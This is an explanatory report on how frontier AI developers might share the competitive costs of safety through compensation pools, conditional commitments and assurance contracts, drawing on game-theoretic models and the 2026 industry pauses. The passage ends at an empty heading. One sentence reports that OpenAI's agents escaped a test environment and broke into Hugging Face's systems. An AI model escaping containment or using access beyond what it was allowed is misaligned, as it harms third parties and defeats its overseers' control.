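# Collective protection for companies that lose ground by paying for safety

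## Why paying for safety can cost a company its market position

Under collective protection, competing companies shield one another from losing business when they pay for safety. A company may delay a product, run another round of tests or turn down a contract it thinks is dangerous. Each of these costs money, and a competitor that skips them can take the company's customers. Most of the practical experience comes from airlines, nuclear operators, clothing brands and medieval merchants, which have all built arrangements to share losses or answer threats together. The main case today is frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

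In this report, a competitive penalty is the profit, market share, funding or official favour that a company loses to rivals because it paid for safety and they did not. The penalty arises only when rivals do not do the same. If a law requires every AI company to spend three months testing each model, all of them pay for the tests, but none loses ground to a rival that skipped them. A protection can therefore work by changing what rivals do or by compensating the company for its loss.

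### Where the penalty comes from

Part of the reason is expense. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list the costs of careful development, which include curating data, testing systems, researching social effects and sometimes doing technical research to make a system reliably safe. Caution can also make the product worse for the buyer, and their example is a speed limit on a self-driving car. Safety work takes staff time too. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that when Anthropic announced a delay in November 2026, it was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

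One company has described this direct cost as bearable so far. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". These safeguards are meant to prevent theft of its models and their use for chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that it could do the same at higher levels of capability. RAND, a research institute, judges the strongest security standard it has described to be "currently not possible".

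A company that pays for safety may lose more from the delay than it spends on the safeguards. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) describes a company that invests more in safety, releases its models later, loses customers, and then risks losing the investors who would have funded the computing power for its next model. A company that decides not to build a lucrative system at all, such as a facial recognition product it considers a threat to civil liberties, permanently loses those sales.

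How much lost time matters depends on the advantage of being first, and economists disagree about how large that is. An early entrant can lock in customers, keep its methods secret and buy up scarce hardware and talent. A late entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to settle. Askell and colleagues cite some studies that find late entrants often do better. They concede that AI may have no first-mover advantage, and they analyze the more pessimistic cases, in which the advantage is at least moderate.

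A government, customer or investor may also retaliate against a company by withdrawing business to punish a safety commitment. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over limits on military use of its models is a recent example. This harm is deliberate, whereas a rival that releases a model sooner may not intend any. Speeding up the safety work would not prevent retaliation, because those who retaliate object to the commitment itself.

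### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose several companies are building similar AI systems, and each would rather come first than second, and second than third. If one of them cuts its spending on safety and moves faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too, to keep their places. Once all of them have cut, the order of finish is roughly what it would have been anyway, but every system is more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and companies may keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

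This is a collective action problem, in which everybody would do better if everybody cooperated, yet each party believes that defecting is in its own interest. Under an older, stricter definition from the philosopher Jon Elster, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each party gains by defecting given what it expects the others to do. The difference affects what kind of help is useful. Only money or punishment will sway a company that would cut corners even if it were certain that its rivals wouldn't, but a company that cuts corners because it expects its rivals to do so might respond to a promise it could believe.

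Cooperation here concerns only the level of safety, so companies can keep to a common testing standard and still compete on price and research. A race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem that leaves both the companies and the public worse off. A price war is also a collective action problem, but not one worth solving, because customers gain from low prices. Competition law exists partly to keep companies competing on price.

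Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not race in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. AI companies face weaker versions of all three. Customers and regulators have trouble judging how safe a model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

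Askell and colleagues name five conditions under which cooperation becomes likelier:

- trust between the developers
- large shared gains if everybody cooperates
- large shared losses if everybody defects
- little exposure for a company whose cooperation goes unreturned
- little advantage for a company that fails to return it

Exposure and advantage both describe the competitive penalty: exposure is what the careful company loses, and advantage is what the careless one gains. The model assumes that companies are motivated only by profit. Askell and colleagues do not find this plausible, but they adopt it as a worst case and warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

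### What the companies have said

Anthropic acted on this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped the commitment, which many readers had taken as a promise to pause even if other companies did not.

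Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others kept training and releasing models without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the rewrite rests on a forecast of the competitive penalty for pausing. It also cited tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that a single company could hardly build alone.

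Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields relevant to international security.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
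- The competitors are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments of that kind themselves. It will then delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

If one competitor adopts a better protection at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

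That leaves out a close race with at least one careless rival, where Anthropic has no duty to delay and the competitive penalty would presumably be heaviest. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in an April update that it may still choose to stop. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July, retains the appendix on competitors.

As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the change was smaller than it looked because the old pledge had an escape clause in a footnote. From the pledge's second version on, Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could relax them if rivals fell short; it now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who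 led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it to a promise that the company would not have kept.

Employees across the industry raised the same concern in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They cited "intense competitive pressure", which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reads as an admission that no developer can slow down alone without falling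 behind. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the argument applies to countries as well as companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

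All this is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but it doesn't measure any actual loss. The belief is also convenient for a company to profess, since nobody can blame it for failing to do something no company can do alone.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Both OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for a joint arrangement, which allows a rough check.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites both the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the level the company classes as "Critical". Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its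 AI Training* (2026) that the company was also shifting resources to safety. In September, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most advanced models.

Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had been a real competitive setback. They used it to show how hard it is for a company to decide to pause when it does not know whether others apply comparable standards.

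Anthropic announced its own delay the same day. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi agrees only in part, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at a near-term cost.

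Executives at both companies report a penalty, but the commercial evidence is harder to reconcile with one. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. In September, the month of its pause, OpenAI halted new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription because Astra was using so much computing capacity, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company with more demand than it can serve does not lose a sale each time a buyer hesitates, and a pause in training might even free some capacity for paying customers. Caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals took more interest in those practices once candidates told them so.

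None of these signs measures revenue or users, and each is weak on its own. The share price rise comes from one morning's trading in a company that had been on the stock market for eleven days. Anthropic had reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion, a fall much larger than the 7% rise. The announcement also combined the delay with proposals for legislation and a large transfer of staff, and it followed a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough against encryption. Investors may have been reacting to any of these. A share price depends on investors' guesses about many years of profit, so it can rise while customers leave.

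Sales figures for the same months would not settle the matter either. Several things happened to each company at once.

OpenAI's pauses followed security breaches, so customers who left in August or September may have done so because of a breach rather than a pause. Anthropic's delay followed no incident, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out, so the two cases are not directly comparable.

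Governments were also interfering. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These restrictions make it hard to find an unrestricted rival to compare with a developer that held back.

Timing is perhaps the largest difficulty. A company that pauses training, as OpenAI did, keeps selling the models it has already trained. It loses ground months later, when its next model is late and a competitor's is not. On 1 December it was still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause had ended, and Anthropic's six-week delay had barely begun. As a listed company, Anthropic will now have to publish quarterly accounts, which should help, but they will not show what it would have earned without the delay.

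The people who report this penalty also use it to argue for common rules. Altman and Brockman presented shared safety standards as the way to keep cautious companies from falling behind, and Amodei wants legislation that would bind everyone. They may well be right about the penalty, since they know their own companies' sales. But a company that asks for common rules also has a strong incentive to describe paying for safety alone as expensive.

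The year's events suggest that a leading developer with more demand than it can serve can survive a pause of several weeks. They provide very little evidence about a year-long pause, or about a third-place company that depends on its next funding round.

### What a protection can do about it

The arrangements that companies have tried or proposed fall into five kinds, according to what each does about the penalty.

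| What the protection does | Typical form | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Makes rivals stop too | A conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if named others make and keep the same promise | The direct cost of safety, which every member still pays |
| Repays the loss | A compensation pool, from which members pay a member that has borne a defined safety cost | The technical lead that rivals gain in the meantime |
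| Makes careless rivals pay | A shared liability pool that charges risky members more | Sales that the careful company has already lost |
| Guarantees demand | A buyer's advance order for the safer product | Punishment by other buyers or by a government |
| Deters retaliation | A joint defence, in which other companies refuse to profit from the punishment | Customers who simply prefer a faster rival |

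Amodei's plan for governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together belongs in the top row. The kinds of protection differ in how much people need to know about the penalty. A pool that repays losses has to estimate them, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that those estimates could be heavily disputed. A conditional commitment doesn't require an estimate, but its members must be able to check whether the others have stopped.

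Ordinary liability insurance pays when a company's product harms someone who then has a claim. A developer that prevents an accident by holding back a dangerous model collects nothing for the sales it gave up. An insurer can reward care with a lower premium, but only if it can tell careful clients from careless ones. Thomas points to the difficulty of doing this in insurance against hacking, where the relevant data are proprietary and soon out of date, and where insurers needed decades to get clients to adopt even basic precautions. The incentive to be careful is weaker still for the largest harms, because the developer knows that a catastrophe would bankrupt it long before it had paid the victims. A shared liability pool also pays for accidents, and it protects a cautious company only to the extent that careless members pay more than they otherwise would.

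## How large a payment must be to make caution worthwhile

A compensation pool works only if it pays enough to change what its members do. To see how much is enough, suppose two companies each choose between racing and being careful. If both race, each earns 60. If both are careful, each earns 85, because neither takes customers from the other and both avoid the accidents that racing makes more likely. If only one is careful, it earns 35 and the racing company earns 95. These figures are invented, and only the differences between them matter.

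Without any payment, both companies race. If its rival is careful, a company earns 95 by racing and 85 by being careful too. If its rival races, it earns 60 by racing and 35 by being careful. Racing earns more either way, so each company ends up with 60, although both would earn 85 if both were careful. This is a collective action problem even by Elster's strict definition.

### A payment between two rivals

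Now suppose the companies sign a contract. Whenever one races and the other is careful, the racing company pays the careful one an amount t. No money moves if both do the same thing. A company's earnings are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 85 | 35 + t |
| Company races | 95 − t | 60 |

Two careful companies will stay careful if neither can gain by switching to racing. That requires 85 ≥ 95 − t, so the payment t must be at least 10. Caution is the better choice whatever the rival does only if a careful company also comes out ahead when its rival races. That requires 35 + t > 60, so t must exceed 25.

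One obvious amount is a windfall payment, in which the racing company hands over the profit on business it won because its rival stopped. Suppose that 20 of its 95 comes from such business. If it hands over all 20, racing alone leaves it with 75, and when both companies are careful, neither has a reason to start racing. But a company that turns careful while its rival races gets only 55, less than the 60 it would earn by racing too. Two racing companies will therefore keep racing, even with the full windfall payment, unless each believes that the other will stop.

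A larger payment reduces how confident a company must be that its rival will be careful. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, and the payment t is between 10 and 25, caution is the better choice when p is at least (25 − t)/15. The company must be certain of its rival at a payment of 10, but a probability of one in three is enough at a payment of 20.

The same conditions hold for any set of payoffs. Write M for what each company earns when both are careful, R when both race, D for racing alone and S for being careful alone. Mutual caution is stable if

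t ≥ D − M,

and caution is best whatever the rival does if, in addition,

t > R − S.

D − M is the advantage and R − S the exposure in Askell and colleagues' list of conditions for cooperation. Here the exposure (25) is larger than the advantage (10), so a payment between the two leaves two stable outcomes. If the advantage were larger, a payment between the two would lead one company to race and pay the other to hold back.

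The rival's windfall is too small to compensate the careful company in full. A company that stops racing alone sees its earnings drop from 60 to 35, a loss of 25, while its rival gains only 20 in extra business. Some of the careful company's customers may buy nothing at all, and it still has to pay for testing. To close the gap, the racing company would have to pay the last 5 out of its other profit, which makes the payment partly a fine. It could afford this, since racing alone earns it 35 more than a mutual race does, perhaps partly because one careful company already makes accidents less likely. After paying 26, it would keep 69, more than the 60 from a mutual race. If the threat of the payment deters companies from racing, no one has to pay it.

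### A rival outside the pool

Suppose a third company, C, is outside the pool that A and B belong to, and A stops while the other two race. A still needs a little over 25 to make stopping worthwhile, and the customers it loses are still worth 20 to whoever wins them. If B and C win half each, B can give A its windfall of 10, but C keeps its own 10, which leaves A about 15 short. If C wins a share m of the lost business, the shortfall is about 25 − 20(1 − m), or 5 + 20m, which rises from 5 when C wins none of the customers to 25 when it wins them all.

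If B made up the difference from its own profit, it would pay out 15 more than it had won from A, while C would keep its 10 and pay nothing. B would therefore do better to leave the pool.

If A and B are both careful and C races, the pool has nothing to share out because C holds the entire windfall. A's and B's claims on each other cancel out, so the money has to come from public funds, from customers willing to pay more for the safer product, or from C itself if a government can tax it. Among frontier developers, C might well be a foreign company that no domestic contract or tax can reach.

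### Letting the companies name the price

The contract above fixed t in advance, but whoever writes it may not know the right figure. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, proposed compensation mechanisms, which are rules under which the companies reveal the figure themselves.

Suppose one company's racing damages a rival, and both companies announce how much damage each unit of racing does. The racing company pays at the rate the rival announced, and the rival receives compensation at the rate the racing company announced. The racing company also pays a small penalty if the two figures differ, so it tries to match the figure it expects from the rival. If both were about to announce too high a figure, the rival would profit from every unit of racing, so it would announce a lower rate to get more of it. If both figures were too low, the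 rival would want less racing and would announce a higher rate. The true damage is the only figure that neither company has a reason to change, and at that rate the racing company chooses the speed that is best for the two together.

When the only choices are racing and caution, it is enough for each company to state what it will pay the other to be careful. Suppose a company expects a mutual race and offers its rival 26 to be careful. The rival accepts, since it would get 61 instead of the 60 from a mutual race, and the first company races and keeps 69. The rival can then offer 11 for the first company's caution, which is enough because the first company would end up with 70 instead of 69. Binding offers can therefore get two companies out of a mutual race even if they don't trust each other.

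A regulator running Varian's mechanism doesn't need to know anything about the damage, but the companies must know each other's costs and profits, and frontier developers keep much of that secret. Varian pointed out that companies that use the mechanism repeatedly can find the right rate by trial and error while knowing very little about each other, but a developer that releases a few major models a year doesn't get many trials.

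Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, dropped the fixed rules and let players make any binding offers they liked before the game began. The result is not always efficient, even if everyone knows everyone else's payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write. An offer could do harm because each player makes offers in its own interest. For example, a company might promise to pay its rival a large sum only if the company itself is careful. This makes its own caution too expensive, so a rival that finds a complete lack of caution unacceptable has to be careful alone. With two players, offers made in turn preserve some kinds of efficient outcome better than simultaneous offers, according to *Alternate contracts for side payments*.

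This is a reason for a compensation pool to settle in advance who pays whom and for what, leaving little to later bargaining. The pool also has reason to check that its members have the cash, because players in Jackson and Wilkie's model can always afford what they promise.

### How many companies will join

A company can let others bear the cost of caution and still benefit from a safer industry. Barrett (1994) studied this problem among countries, whose treaties no third party can enforce, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In both of his models, an agreement achieves little when many countries share the resource it is meant to protect.

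In a simple example, five developers each decide whether to be careful. Caution costs a developer 30, and each careful developer makes the industry safer by an amount worth 12 to each of the five, including itself. If only two were careful, each would get 24 and lose 6, so a group of two would not last. Three careful developers would each get 36 and gain 6. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then stop being careful. But a fourth developer has no reason to join, since it gets 36 without paying anything if it stays out and would net only 18 as a member. The agreement stops at three members, although each developer would net 30 if all five took part.

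If the benefit rises from 12 to 20, two developers can cover their costs, so the agreement stops at two. Fewer developers take part even though more is at stake. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* gives the general form of this result. It finds that three countries can be too many for some problems and 200 can be a small number for others, but that cooperation among all the world's countries lasts only when they gain little from it.

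Having few frontier developers makes an agreement easier. The FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* notes that the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty succeeded with four member countries. But the developers would gain a lot by avoiding a catastrophe, and in Barrett's theory large gains make a broad agreement less likely.

Karp and Simon (2012) reply that the consensus that coalitions will be small rests on a few special examples. In a more general setting, they find conditions under which a coalition can be large even though the gains are large. They also show that a fall in the cost of cutting pollution can increase membership. If the same is true of safety research, lowering its cost would make it easier to attract companies to a pool. Companies within one country can also have a court enforce their contract, which Barrett's countries cannot, so his pessimism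 applies best to agreements between American and Chinese developers.

Deposits are one way to manage without a strong enforcer. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) describes a scheme in which every player is first asked to pay a deposit. If anyone refuses, those who paid get their money back and everyone plays the ordinary game. If all pay, each player gets its deposit back only if it contributes its share.

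In the two-company model, a deposit of 26 would be enough. Once both companies have paid, a company with a careful rival earns 85 by being careful and 69 by racing. If the rival races, the company earns 35 by being careful and 34 by racing, so caution is better in both cases. Paying the deposit is also safe, because if the rival refuses to pay, the company gets its 26 back and earns the 60 it would have had anyway. With the windfall payment of 20, each company still needed some confidence in the other. The deposit removes that need without anybody losing money. However, it ties up capital, and someone both companies trust has to hold the money and decide who has forfeited it. Since a single refusal cancels the scheme, its founders must also choose carefully whose participation they require.

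### Models of an AI race

Economists and AI researchers have built more detailed models of the race itself. These models reach different conclusions on several points that matter to a pool, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

The earliest model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

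If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared technology or mergers. A windfall payment would have a similar effect, because a team that receives part of the winner's profit has less reason to mind losing.

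Surprisingly, the model shows that more information about capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and about 42% when each knows both. A team that can see a rival just behind it cuts its precautions. This seems to count against the monitoring that any compensation pool needs.

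*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because its firms can react to each other over time. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, only racing is stable. If it is high enough, firms pace themselves without any agreement. At risk levels in between, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the two-company model with a payment between 10 and 25.

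Pacing in that middle range can depend on each firm being able to see when the other breaks away. If firms can hide new models before deploying them, a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and if the delay is long enough, pacing fails. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot punish anybody, so they can use what they know only to judge how close the race is. The pacing model is therefore the better guide when companies have an agreement to enforce.

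One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples suggests that a small payment can sometimes be enough. A firm with a small lead faces a rival that races whatever happens. If the leader slows until the rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. A payment of about 1.5% of the leader's expected profit would make up the difference. The parameters are illustrative, so the example doesn't show how large a payment would need to be in practice.

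A separate group of models deals with rewards and sanctions. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) extends the earlier *To regulate or not* (2019). In its game, a company that skips precautions saves their cost and develops s times as fast, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. When the race is short and the prize large, the interests of the individual company and the group conflict only if the probability of disaster lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, this range is 33% to 78%. Below it, skipping precautions is better for the companies as a group, and above it, companies take precautions without rewards or sanctions. Copying what the rival did last time does not help.

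Companies in this game imitate whoever is doing well. In a large population, caution tends to spread if it earns more than racing does when rivals are evenly split between careful and racing companies. In the two-company model, caution meets this condition once the payment exceeds 17.5. A windfall payment of 20 would therefore be enough for caution to tend to spread, even though it cannot guarantee caution between two wary rivals.

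Han and colleagues found that punishing unsafe companies can also suppress racing where racing does more good than harm, and that rewarding safe ones avoids this in several scenarios. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that choose whether to sign a safety agreement, with sanctions only for signatories that break it. In the lower part of the range where interests conflict, the most successful strategy was to sign, be careful with a rival that had also signed, race against one that had not, and punish cheats, which sign and then race. Cheats survived when punishing them cost the punisher about as much as it cost them. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

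These findings have two large limitations. In this game, a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk, so the claim that racing is sometimes better for everyone doesn't account for harm to the public. The simulations also modeled 100 companies that learn by imitation, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and their executives know one another.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the present race as three developers moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4%. One developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less, because its rivals slow only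 part of the way.

Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each developer wants the commercial prize, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. Removing the contest for the prize before addressing the second reason closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. That is encouraging for a pool, because a pool can share the prize. But the figure depends on the order, and the average over both orders is 65%, or 44% if a full-speed race carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their computing power on research, so the contest's importance is partly an assumption. He takes the risk and speed figures from a scenario and does not offer them as estimates.

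He also found that requiring all three developers to put 25% of their computing power into safety research, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. In this model at least, a pool that reimbursed safety research but not lost time would leave most of the danger in place.

Most of the recent models have only two players, so they cannot show how an outsider would affect an agreement. The two-player models include Fudenberg and Koh's and two models of competition between states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The latter acknowledges that the real race may have many players, including private companies.

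### False claims, reluctant members and disputed losses

In the two-company model everyone can see who is careful and what it cost. Real pools have to manage without that knowledge.

Moral hazard is the tendency of a protected party to take less care, or to claim more often, because others bear the cost. Suppose a company's next model is turning out badly and would earn only 40 in a race instead of 60. If the pool pays 26 for a safety pause, the company can announce one and collect 61 in all, and its rival will have paid for a commercial failure. Protection can also weaken earlier precautions, because a company that knows the pool will cover a pause has less reason to do the work that would make one unnecessary.

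Insurers deal with this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, and the thresholds allow the same approach here. A company that is careful alone earns 50 less than it would if both companies were careful. A payment of 26 covers about half of that loss and is still enough to make caution worthwhile. A payment above 50 would be dangerous, because a careful company would earn more when its rival raced than when its rival was also careful, and might prefer to provoke a race.

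Adverse selection is the tendency of a pool to attract the members most likely to claim or least willing to comply. Imagine three companies with a 10%, 20% and 60% chance of having to pause in a given year, and a pool that pays 25 for each pause. If all contribute equally, each owes 7.5 a year. The first expects to get back only 2.5, so it leaves. The contribution then rises to 10, and the second, which expects 5, also leaves, so the third is left insuring itself. Charging each company according to its risk would prevent this, but only if the pool can measure that risk.

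Frontier developers have one reason to stay that ordinary policyholders lack. If membership turns a mutual race into mutual caution, each company in the two-company model gains 25, far more than the 5 that the first company would lose on its contributions. But this gives the first company a reason to stay only if it believes that its own departure would restart the race. Companies that intend to break the rules are a different problem, because joining costs them little, and the cheats in Han and colleagues' simulations did join.

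The hardest practical question may be how much business a company lost. US airlines once handed over the extra revenue they earned when a strike grounded a competitor, and it was at least easy to confirm that the competitor had stopped flying. A developer that delays a model may lose a great deal of business and still grow, because the whole market is growing. Its rival's new customers may have come for a lower price or a better product. As with the pauses of 2026, part of the loss may not show up in sales for months. The company claiming payment will estimate a larger loss than the company paying, and settling the matter may require competitors to open their sales records to each other or to an auditor.

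Measurement errors can make the agreement fail. In the two-company model, the true windfall is 20 and mutual caution needs a payment of at least 10, so if the auditors detect less than half of the racing company's extra sales, racing becomes profitable again. A fixed sum for each month of a pause would remove the need to estimate those sales, but it would overpay some companies and pay others too little to make pausing worthwhile.

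## Commitments that bind only if rivals are bound too

In its full form, a conditional commitment among rivals has five steps:

1. The companies fix the terms: what each must do, who must sign and how anyone will check.
2. Each company signs, but its signature does not yet oblige it to do anything.
3. The number of signatures reaches a threshold set in the terms.
4. Everybody's duties begin on the same day.
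5. If one company breaks its promise, the others may stop keeping theirs.

In the two-company model, a company that is careful alone earns 35, while each company earns 60 if both race. A binding conditional commitment removes the risk of being careful alone. If the rival also signs, both companies are careful and each earns 85. If it doesn't, the commitment never takes effect, and the company can still race and earn 60.

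The right to stop also gives signatories a reason not to cheat. If the model's figures are monthly earnings and the agreement is meant to run for seven months, a company that secretly races earns 10 a month more than it would by complying until its rival notices, then 25 a month less once both are racing. Cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than five of the seven months. This assumes that the rival catches up as soon as it starts racing again. A developer that had secretly trained a better AI model would keep its lead for a while, so cheating could be profitable even if the rival noticed much sooner.

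### Assurance contracts

Economists call a promise that binds only if others are bound too an assurance contract. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) illustrates the problem such contracts address with a town that needs a dike against a flood. If the others build the dike, a resident who helps gets 900 and one who stays at home gets 950. If the others don't build it, a resident who helps loses 100 in wasted effort. Staying at home is better either way, so nobody builds the dike and the town floods.

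Residents have two reasons to stay at home. They don't want to work on a dike that will never be finished, and they would like to enjoy one that other people have built. The mayor can remove the risk of wasted work by announcing that building will start only if enough people turn up. To stop free riding as well, the mayor has to make it conditional on everyone agreeing to help. Then nobody can get 950 by letting others do the work, and each resident gets either 900 or nothing.

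But the town now floods if one resident refuses. If agreeing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects somebody else to refuse will stay at home, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling. Signing would be harder for frontier developers, who might have to let inspectors in or explain to investors why they are prepared to slow down.

The all-or-nothing rule also depends on a threat to abandon the agreement if anyone refuses to sign, which people may not believe. In the earlier example of five developers, each would net 30 if all five were careful. Suppose they agree to begin only when all five have signed, and the fifth refuses. The other four would still net 18 each by going ahead without it, and the fifth would get 48 without being careful. If the fifth expects them to go ahead, it won't sign.

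Tabarrok invented the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays signatories a bonus if the contract fails. The sponsor sets the number of signatures required (K), the price each signatory pays if the contract succeeds (S), and the bonus each receives if it fails (F). Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes Tabarrok's example of a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. If each paid $80, each would gain $20.

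Suppose the sponsor requires all ten signatures and offers a bonus of $5. The payoffs for one person are then:

| | The other nine sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $20 | $5 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the sponsor never has to pay the bonus.

The sponsor has to know roughly what the project is worth to people. Tabarrok also considers a case in which each person's valuation is private and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. With a large group, a contract on the terms that earn the sponsor the most succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives a related reason to doubt that these contracts can raise much money, which is that it is usually hard to find many people who value the project above some minimum.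 Tabarrok is more optimistic. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he reports that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. Laboratory stakes are tiny compared with a frontier developer's.

A foundation or a government could offer such a bonus to AI companies. In the five-developer example, a bonus of 5 would remove the fear of signing in vain, because a signatory would get 30 if the agreement began and 5 if it didn't. But the bonus would not persuade a fifth developer that expected the other four to go ahead anyway, or a company that expected to win the race and thought it would lose more than 5 by slowing down.

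### What the companies have promised

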